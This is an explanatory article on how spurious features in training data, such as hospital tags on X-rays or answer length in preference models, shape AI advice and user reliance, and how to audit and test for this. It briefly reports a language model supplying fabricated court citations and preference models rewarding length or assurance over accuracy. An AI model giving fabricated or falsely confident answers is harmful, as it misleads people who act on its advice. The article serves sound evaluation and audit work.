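# How irrelevant or misleading features in AI training data shape user reliance on AI advice

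## How misleading features pass from training data to a user's decision

A misleading feature is any property of an input, explanation or answer that carries no valid information about the right answer but still changes an AI system's advice or a person's response to it. Both a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray and a confident tone can be misleading features. Many of these features originate in training data. AI systems learn from past examples that contain patterns irrelevant to the question, and ordinary training does not separate these from the relevant ones. A user, such as a radiologist viewing an AI system's second opinion or someone asking a chatbot about a medicine, then decides whether to act on the output.

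### A hospital tag on an X-ray

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from a hypothetical case in which an engineer receives a finished neural network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it depends on a hospital tag in the images. The researchers then deliberately built models with this kind of flaw. For one model, they took children's hand X-rays, which radiologists use to judge bone age, and pasted an "MGH" tag onto the images from the pre-puberty stage. After training, adding the tag to an image that the network had placed in another stage switched its prediction to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time.

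The tag is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. The network has learned to use the tag instead of relevant evidence, which is called a *shortcut*.

Standard testing misses this shortcut because developers score the model on images held back from their own data. Those images have the same tags in the same places, so the shortcut gives right answers there too. The shortcut stops working at a hospital that tags its images differently.

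Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the gap in a naturally occurring case. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model trained on both institutions scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. Yet its score of 0.931 on the pooled images was higher than its score on either institution's images alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

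The difference in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals explains most of that. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, ranking them by hospital alone gives the correct order 73% of the time and a tie another 25%. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of roughly 0.86 without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked their test images this way and got 0.861.

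The researchers also deliberately varied how common pneumonia was in each hospital's data. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, a network scored 0.899 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.641 at Indiana. With 5% at both, the scores were 0.739 and 0.732. The balanced network did much worse on the usual test, which uses the training hospitals, but better at Indiana. However, Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, and the margins of error there are wide.

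Those networks date from 2018, but newer models still have the problem to varying degrees. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 foundation models (large models that developers train broadly and then adapt) for pathology slides, several of which grouped images more strongly by medical centre than by biology. For chest X-rays, the common example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Their own classifier, which they built on a newer model of medical images and text, scored 0.840 and 0.812. The gap is far smaller, but the drain labels used to measure it are unreliable. Three of the five images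 they checked by eye showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

### Where shortcuts come from

Some spurious correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network meant to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so the background also predicts the label. Data collection introduces other correlations, such as when every waterbird picture in a dataset has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does.

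Chest drains are a standard treatment for a collapsed lung, so the two are correlated outside the dataset, as birds and their habitats are. In the pneumonia data, the correlation between hospital and diagnosis came from how the images were collected and labelled. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive. When those images are pooled with a collection that has few positives, the hospital becomes a predictor of the pneumonia label.

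Models can learn to rely on misleading features even though relevant evidence is usually present as well. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, but the labels do not specify which evidence should produce the match. According to the survey, models tend to use easier and less noisy features. A printed tag, unlike early arthritis, looks the same in every image. Very large networks can also memorise the few training examples on which the misleading feature fails, so they never need the relevant one.

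Shortcuts can also come from cues less obvious than a tag. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but also from most other regions of the image on their own. In a December 2024 study from Dartmouth Health, networks were given implausible targets and predicted from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans (AUC 0.63, as quoted in Medical Independent, 2025) and which avoid beer (0.73). Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes this to differences in equipment and clinical site, and adds that when the researchers blocked one such cue, the networks used another. Some cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks can classify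 sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a model does not necessarily use all the information an analyst can read out of it. In one experiment it describes, a researcher removed most of the hospital information from a pathology model's internal features. The AUC for guessing the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease prediction hardly depended on the hospital information.

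### Reliance and trust

A shortcut that a model has learned affects a decision only if someone acts on the model's output. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following AI advice, while *trust* is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. For example, a doctor at the end of a shift may follow a recommendation she half doubts.

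*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, and *appropriate reliance* is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A model's failure to flag a disease also counts as advice, so a clinician who sends a patient home because the model missed a collapsed lung has over-relied. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating a decision that a person should have kept as over-reliance, but that is harder to score against a right answer.

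### Three routes to the user

A misleading feature can reach the user through the advice, through the explanation or through the wording.

Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may instead learn to detect the chest drains used to treat them. A patient in an emergency department has not yet been treated and so has no drain, and the network may classify the collapsed lung as healthy. The user sees an ordinary negative result that doesn't show how the network reached it.

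Besides causing wrong answers, misleading features can lead a user to count the same evidence twice. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they compared fracture patients with controls matched on patient traits and on hospital variables such as the scanner, the AUC dropped to 0.52, about chance. This does not happen with every model, since another team's fracture model held at 0.99 under a similar check with fewer variables. A clinician who already knows that the patient is old and has fallen may treat the network's opinion as new evidence, when it partly repeats those facts. In a simulation without clinicians, this double counting did only modest harm, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.86 for a model that combined image and patient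 data directly.

The explanation shown with a model's advice can also mislead users, even when the advice is sound. A *feature-based explanation* is meant to show which words, image regions or variables most influenced a model's output; for an X-ray it is usually a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues pasted tags onto images and ran them through models that did not depend on tags. The heatmaps still highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap for a model that uses only the tag was between 0.41 and 0.81, on a scale where unrelated images score close to zero. A radiologist who saw such a heatmap could reasonably but wrongly suspect that the model relied on the tag.

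A *surface feature* is a property of how an answer is worded or laid out, such as its length, tone or greeting, rather than of what it says. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that assertive phrasing, citations and neat structure lead users to mistake polish for reliability, because language models write fabricated content as fluently as facts. They mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent citations from a language model. The incident cannot show that tone misled the lawyers, but it is the kind of error we would expect if the argument is right.

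Training data affects surface features of an answer, such as length and assurance, by a separate route. Developers often train language models with a *preference model*, which learns from human choices between answers and then scores new ones. If the people choosing tend to prefer longer or more assured answers regardless of accuracy, the preference model can learn to give those answers higher scores. Training the language model to get higher scores then makes its answers longer or more assured.

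### Why one feature can err in both directions

A misleading feature can cause over-reliance by pushing a user towards accepting wrong advice, or under-reliance by pushing them away from correct advice. It can also push them towards accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, in which case they make the right decision for a bad reason. These cases can offset the harmful ones, so users' average accuracy can look respectable despite the misleading feature.

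The chest drain example shows both errors. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports a model that was over-confident on images with a drain and under-confident on images without one. A clinician who relied on the displayed confidence would accept a confident false alarm for a patient whose lung had already re-expanded around the drain, and would overrule a correct but low-confidence detection for an untreated patient. Not every model has this pattern. The one that Pedersen and colleagues tested was over-confident in both groups.

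When a heatmap highlights a tag, a reader who ignores the heatmap may follow bad advice if the model does use the tag, while a reader who trusts the heatmap may reject a good reading if the model doesn't use it.

### When a cue is informative

Whether a feature is misleading depends as much on the population as on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates the role of the task with pictures of birds. The background is a spurious feature when the task is to identify the bird, but if the task is to sort the pictures by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird is spurious. The population mattered in predicting pneumonia labels, where knowing the hospital helped among patients of Mount Sinai and the NIH but did not help in Indiana.

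Zech and colleagues observe that a model which exploits common medical practice, such as the use of portable scanners for sicker patients, might generalise well to new hospitals and still be of little clinical use. In the hip-fracture data, hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image network did. Someone forecasting demand for surgery could reasonably use those variables, but they would not help a radiologist who wants to know what is visible in the bone. A cue's value therefore depends on whether it separates right advice from wrong in the cases this user will meet, and whether it adds anything to what the user already knows.

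Studies differ on whether a model's hedged wording tracks its accuracy. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), answers that a Qwen model gave from its own knowledge were right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote "likely" or "I believe", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". Users would benefit from heeding these words, but the model used none of them in 67% of its answers, and those answers were right 58.7% of the time.

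In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker signal in five open-weight models that were not asked to state their confidence. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but only 24.7% of wrong answers had a hedge, as did 11.1% of right ones. A user who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would accept about three-quarters of the errors and discard one correct answer in nine. On these figures, I think the hedge is informative but not enough to rely on alone.

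The level of confidence behind a hedge also changes with the task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated how confident 13 models were when they used each hedging phrase on 11 datasets, by sampling repeated answers and counting contradictions. Predicting GPT-5's confidence from the phrase alone gave an average error of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. The study measured the models' consistency, not their accuracy, but it similarly suggests that users who learn how far to trust "probably" on trivia questions may not be able to apply that to medical ones.

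The length of an AI's answer can depend on details unrelated to the question. When Sadi and colleagues asked five models harmless medical questions, the answers were about 45% longer if the prompt said the user was a patient, physician or researcher than if it gave no role. A user who took the extra length as a sign of a better-supported answer would be responding to an effect of their own prompt.

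## Finding out which misleading features a model uses

An audit for misleading features has three steps. The auditor lists features that might affect the model without good reason, compares the model's outputs on existing cases with and without each feature, and adds or removes the feature in individual cases to see whether the output changes. Editing cases takes the most work, so the first two steps narrow the list. The third step can show that the model uses a feature, but whether the feature is misleading depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues leave that judgement to domain experts.

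### Listing candidate features

The people who collect the data often know which irrelevant details vary with the diagnosis. The 2019 review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* gives early examples. One model was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler, and surgical markings on the skin raised another model's melanoma scores. For bone X-rays, the 2026 review *Who Is the Surgeon Now* suggests looking at image traits specific to one scanner vendor, projection artefacts that correlate with the patient's level of pain, and implants, which reveal earlier surgery.

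Experts will miss cues that a model uses but people cannot see. Networks can recognise race from chest X-rays and brain scans, as the 2023 paper *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes. Software can suggest more candidates. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses how often things occur together to find unanticipated associations in models that combine images and text, and people then decide which ones matter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers that a preference model had scored.

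### Comparing cases with and without the feature

Suppose a model calls 60% of lesions photographed with a ruler malignant, and 20% of those photographed without one. A perfectly accurate model could produce the same gap if doctors mostly measure the lesions that worry them. The auditor should therefore look at cases where the feature is present but the correct label is the opposite of what it suggests, here benign lesions with a ruler. If the model calls a larger share of these malignant than of benign lesions without a ruler, it may be relying on the ruler.

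A higher error rate on benign lesions photographed with a ruler suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model uses the ruler. The benign lesions that doctors choose to measure may look more like cancer than other benign lesions do, in which case the model would make more errors on them even if it ignored the ruler.

### Adding the feature and counting what moves

The third step addresses this with a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of an input that differ only in the feature under test. If the auditor erases the ruler from a photograph and the diagnosis changes, the ruler caused the change, because the lesion looks the same in both versions.

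The *spurious score* of Adebayo and colleagues summarises many such pairs in one number. The auditor takes inputs that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the class the feature goes with in the training data, then adds the feature to each. The score is the share of these inputs that the model now assigns to that class.

For example, an auditor has 200 untagged hand X-rays that a network has placed in stages other than pre-puberty. She pastes the hospital tag onto each one, and the network moves 176 of them to pre-puberty, which gives a score of 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as dependent on a feature when the score is above 0.85, so this network qualifies. But with 200 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.92, so the true score could be below the threshold.

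They call a model normal if its score stays below 0.1 for every class and every feature they planted. The two cut-offs gave them clearly distinct models to experiment on, but a model in practical use can score between them. At a score of 0.4, the tag would still decide the outcome for four in ten of these images.

Some features can't be pasted onto an image and have to be generated. *RoentMod*, a 2026 system that generates modified chest X-rays, adds a disease to a scan that had no findings. When its developers ran existing models on the original and modified scans, the predicted probability of other diseases rose too. The models may be using a shortcut, since diseases often occur together in the training data, but the generated image may also contain signs that fit more than one disease.

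A patient's age is even harder to edit. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) changes the training data instead. In the NIH chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung were on average 51.3 years old, and those without it 48.2. The researchers removed examples until the gap was 11.2 years, and models trained on this version encoded age more strongly. They also trained models on a balanced version for comparison. Zech and colleagues had similarly varied the pneumonia rates of their two hospitals. The method requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

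### Whether explanations reveal the feature

Reading a model's explanations would be quicker than editing hundreds of cases. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal the misleading features a model uses. They planted three kinds of feature in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a text tag, vertical stripes, and a background blur that people can hardly see. They then compared networks that depended on one of these features with clean networks that used none.

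The heatmap scores measure how similar two maps look. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays.

| What the measure tests | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known feature | Dependent network on images with the feature, against an ideal map that marks only the feature | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
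| Warning when the feature is unknown | Dependent and clean networks, both on images without the feature | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarms | Dependent and clean networks, both on images with the feature | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high value is good only in the first row. Heatmaps marked the tag when the network depended on it and the image contained it, but they largely missed the blur. The third row reflects the false highlighting described earlier, where a clean network's heatmap of a tagged image looks moderately like that of a network that depends on the tag. Guided backpropagation had the best detection score but also the highest false-alarm score, so choosing a method by detection alone would be a mistake.

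The second row is harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two networks' heatmaps of untagged images did differ. The researchers still conclude that such heatmaps do not reveal the defect. I doubt the difference helps an auditor, who usually has no clean network for comparison and cannot find a tag in an untagged image.

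They also tested *concept activation*, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a feature the auditor names. The auditor collects images that show the feature, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images, and checks whether moving in that direction raises the score. This method detected the tag and the stripes and raised no false alarms on clean networks, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not statistically distinguish networks that relied on a misleading feature from clean ones.

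The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given test image. When a network depended on the planted feature and the test image contained it, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too, even when the feature was the blur. The auditor still has to choose the right test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard check of such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that come from the test image's true class. This share also rose for the defective networks, which could reassure an auditor who didn't know about the feature.

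### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess a dog-breed classifier with the help of an explanation or with predictions alone. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious features and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

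| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Dependent model, not told | Dependent model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the dependent model only when they had both concept activation and the warning. Those who got the warning but saw only predictions still rated it 4. Without the warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept activation gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the dependent model a 3. These explanations therefore had some effect on their own, but a neutral rating of 3 would not keep a defective model out of use.

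Concept activation probably has the advantage because it scores a named feature, while viewers of a heatmap have to work out what the highlighted region means. The study used dog photographs, and a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants also judged a model as a whole, whereas a clinician who sees a biased model's heatmap has to decide about one patient.

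Newer explanation methods still miss some misleading features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge. It discusses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components that people then try to interpret. These show promise when the spurious feature is simple, but they often find nothing when applied to data unlike the training data.

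### Cues in text

Counterfactual pairs are harder to make for text, because removing a word can change what a sentence means. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the process for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. Their main test used two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

To find candidate features, the researchers had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose 625 surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". The model wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172 patterns. They kept those that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then selected the ten that scored highest on a combination of strength, coverage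 and precision.

The screening step uses the comparison described above for rulers. The researchers measured how often the classifier predicted the label linked to a pattern when the pattern was present but the correct label contradicted it. They compared this with how often it predicted the same label on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers.

To create counterfactual pairs, GPT-4o then rewrote each example to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible. The code for detecting the pattern checked that it was gone, and another language model checked that the meaning still supported the same label. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. The researchers counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered the predicted probability of the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically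 significant.

The pairs confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Screening alone would have led an auditor to report four patterns for RoBERTa that the pairs did not confirm. The largest effects came from words that the two sentences share. Without this overlap, the predicted probability that the first sentence implies the second was 11 to 15 points lower.

The pattern with the strongest correlation in the data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but Ravuru and Srivastava could not confirm that either classifier used it. They take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this example supports it only weakly. The average drop for the pattern was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation, which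 they did confirm. The pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so there may have been too few pairs to confirm a real effect.

Results on two other tasks show why a person still has to review the list. In film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "superb" were strongly associated with the label, but the researchers confirmed none of the patterns they could test. The rewrites keep the sentiment, so the classifier presumably recognised it from the remaining words. In online comments, the researchers removed ten patterns jointly and confirmed all of them as cues for toxicity. Several were mentions of race or religion, which are clearly misleading. Another was derogatory terms such as "idiot", and removing these lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so confirming that the model uses a cue does not show that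 the cue is irrelevant.

UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic and style. A rewrite also changes more than the pattern itself, and the researchers often removed several patterns at once, so each measurement is an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern.

### The pull of style on preference models

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so a preference model that favours length is not necessarily wrong. The auditor needs a benchmark for how much preference for length is reasonable. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used human ratings as this benchmark. They trained preference models of several sizes on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where users' votes show which answer people preferred.

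They then calculated how strongly the model's choice and the human choice each correlated with the longer answer, using pairs held back from training. Both correlations used the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two yes-or-no variables go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. In an invented example with 1,000 pairs, the longer answer comes first half the time, and neither people's nor the model's preference for it depends on its position. If people prefer the longer answer in 600 pairs, phi is 0.2. If the model prefers it in 700, phi is 0.4. The difference suggests that the model gives length more weight than the people whose votes it learned from do.

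Wang and colleagues found such a difference for both length and formatting, and length had the larger effect. The difference tended to shrink as the models grew and were trained on more data. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer and 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly level when the preferred answer was longer and rose when it was shorter. This suggests that the model first learned the easy rule of preferring longer answers, then spent most of its training learning the exceptions.

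The comparison detects only a preference for length beyond that of the human voters. If voters reward length regardless of quality, a model that matches them exactly passes the test and still has the bias. Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that this risk depends on who does the rating. Adjusting for style barely changed their models' results on a test set that trained annotators had rated under strict quality control, but it changed the results substantially on crowdsourced ratings and on ratings by GPT-4.

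*BiasReducer* (2026) includes a more direct test, similar to UNMASK's screening step. The test uses 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A preference model that relies on length or formatting would get these pairs wrong. A low score shows that a model needs repair, but the test does not separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

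### Features that nobody listed

Pasting a tag onto images only tests for that tag. To find features that nobody has named, some methods group a model's heatmaps and let a person look for odd groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried this with features they knew were there. The groups were almost perfect for simple synthetic images in which background brightness correlated with the label. For portraits in which gender correlated with hair colour, they got no usable groups. Even where the method worked, they usually had to draw the groups by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know about the feature could have done the same.

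In some of the failures, the method found a different feature from the one Delzer and Bender were looking for. It grouped the portraits by background colour. In tissue slides from two hospitals, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, which had all ended up in one class by chance. Delzer and Bender therefore count these features as distractions, but an auditor with no particular feature in mind could add them to the list of candidates.

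A misleading feature can also affect only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, found several distinct shortcut patterns within single datasets, which differed in location and error rate. A map averaged over the whole dataset can hide these patterns. Their method groups images by pattern, but the auditor has to name an attribute to test, such as sex, and needs data that include it.

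The most encouraging result on finding unknown features comes from sound recordings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an automated search for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings that influence a classifier's output. The researchers planted five spurious sounds in the training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The search clearly identified three of the four but described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. The search did much better than the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2022, but distinct planted sounds may be easier to find than the shortcuts in real data.

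### Test data that share the flaw

An audit can also fail when its test data have the same flaw as the training data, which is why standard testing misses a hospital tag. Delzer and Bender trained a network to detect cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals, with 98% of the cancer images coming from one and 98% of the healthy images from the other. The network was right 99% of the time on 200 validation images with the same imbalance, but 55% of the time on a balanced test set of 6,800 images.

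The network got two of the 200 validation images wrong, and those two were the only examples of one of the rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination would have shown 0% for that group, which is a warning sign. But two images are too few to rely on, so an auditor needs to collect more of the rare cases before drawing a conclusion.

Test sets for preference models can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues got erratic results on a set of programming questions that each paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same language model. In the pairs from one of the four models, Claude 3 Haiku, the correct answer was usually the shorter one, with a correlation of −0.62 between correctness and length. For the other three models, the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05. A preference model that favoured short answers would have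 scored well on the Haiku pairs, and the researchers removed them from the test.

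## Testing whether a feature changes users' reliance

An audit can show that a feature changes a model's output, but testing whether it also changes what people do requires an experiment with people. Suppose a company's chatbot answers yes-or-no questions about medicines, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. Some answers open with "I'm completely certain about this", and the company has found that this sentence is as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The company wants to know whether the sentence makes users follow wrong advice.

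### Crossing the feature with the quality of the advice

The company needs to test both right and wrong advice, each with and without the sentence. If it tested only right advice, a sentence that makes people follow all advice would look helpful. Testing only wrong advice would not show whether the sentence helps people accept right answers.

The two versions of each answer should form a counterfactual pair, meaning they are identical except for the sentence being tested. Each question should appear in both versions, shown to different people, so that one condition doesn't get harder questions than the other. The advice must be right equally often with and without the sentence. Otherwise the sentence helps predict whether the advice is right, and it is reasonable for people to respond to it.

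Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave everyone an overall verdict, and half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications. The researchers selected 64 cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement looked like a sign of reliability but wasn't one, so if people followed the advice more when they saw it, they were responding to a misleading feature.

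The same requirement applies to other features, such as the words highlighted beside an occupation prediction or the greeting in a trivia game.

### Asking before and after the advice

In the company's experiment, each participant reads a question, answers yes or no, sees the chatbot's advice and then gives a final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers need the first answer to tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with correct advice recognised that it was right or already thought the same.

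Recording the first answer before the feature appears has a statistical advantage too. The company can restrict its analysis to people who started out right, or to people who started out wrong, and the groups with and without the sentence remain comparable, because the sentence cannot have influenced an answer that came before it. (This can fail late in a long session, when earlier advice may have changed how people answer on their own.)

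Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice makes an experiment less realistic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before the advice arrives, and that people may cling to a first answer. If so, the experiment will understate how often users would follow advice if they saw it straight away. Most researchers use the design anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with behavioural data, and 20 of them asked for an answer before the advice.

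Mishra and colleagues instead showed the car and the advice together, so they could measure how often people followed right and wrong advice, but not how often it changed their minds. If the company's users normally see the chatbot's answer first, the company could add a smaller group that gets the advice immediately and check whether the sentence has a similar effect there.

### Choices that affect the result

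If every participant sees answers with and without the sentence, the company can compare each person's responses to the two versions and needs fewer people. But participants may notice that the sentence comes and goes and guess what the study is about. Seeing one version may also change how they react to the other. For instance, they may distrust the plain answers after a "completely certain" one looked wrong. Giving each person only one version avoids these problems. Mishra and colleagues combined the two approaches. Each participant either always or never saw the separate verdicts, but everyone judged both cars on which the verdicts agreed and cars on which they conflicted.

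**Feedback.** Schemmer and colleagues told participants whether they were right on two practice tasks, but not on the 16 tasks that counted. If participants got feedback on every task, they could learn during the experiment that the sentence is uninformative, and the measured effect would combine their first reaction with what they had learned. The company should give participants the same feedback its users get. People who ask about medicines rarely find out that an answer was wrong, so withholding feedback is realistic here. It would be less realistic for a programmer who runs the suggested code a minute later.

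Participants with nothing at stake may accept advice just to finish sooner. Schemmer and colleagues paid a base of €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right decision, up to €1.92 for all 16 tasks. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50 but required people to look at each car for at least 20 seconds. Neither arrangement resembles the stakes of a medical decision, and Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth a lot to them. A bonus that treats all errors alike can also produce misleading results, since wrongly declaring two drugs safe is worse than wrongly avoiding them. The payment could reflect that difference.

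Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time and each participant answers 40 questions. Only four questions then come with wrong advice. A participant who would answer 70% of those four correctly without advice makes about three decisions that can reveal over-reliance. If half of the advice were wrong, the same participant would make about 14.

Schemmer and colleagues took this second approach. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was right on 86% of reviews. The researchers selected reviews so that participants saw correct advice only half the time. Seeing so many errors might make participants warier than real users, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. Withholding feedback limits this effect because participants then notice fewer of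 the errors, and the company could check for it by running a second group at the model's true error rate.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used simulated AI advice. Simulation allows a clean comparison because the researcher can attach a right and a wrong answer to the same question. However, a real model's errors cluster on certain kinds of question, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so it is safest to use the chatbot's own mistakes as the wrong advice.

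### Measuring who changed their mind

With answers from before and after the advice, the company can calculate two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues defined. *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right:

Relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switched to the right advice ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong and the AI right

*Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong:

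Relative self-reliance = cases in which the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect judgement scores 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A low score on the first indicates under-reliance, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance.

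In the hotel-review experiment, with 199 participants in the analysis, relative AI reliance was 0.30 for people who saw only the model's verdict and 0.39 for people who also saw the words that influenced it. Relative self-reliance was 0.72 without the words and 0.69 with them. The difference in AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the difference in self-reliance was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not simply make people follow more advice, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly too. That inference is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in self-reliance, calculated from their reported test statistic, runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. The data are therefore compatible with a fall as large as the 9-point gain in AI reliance.

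*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off between relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Explanations that showed similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 points lower with examples than with no explanation.

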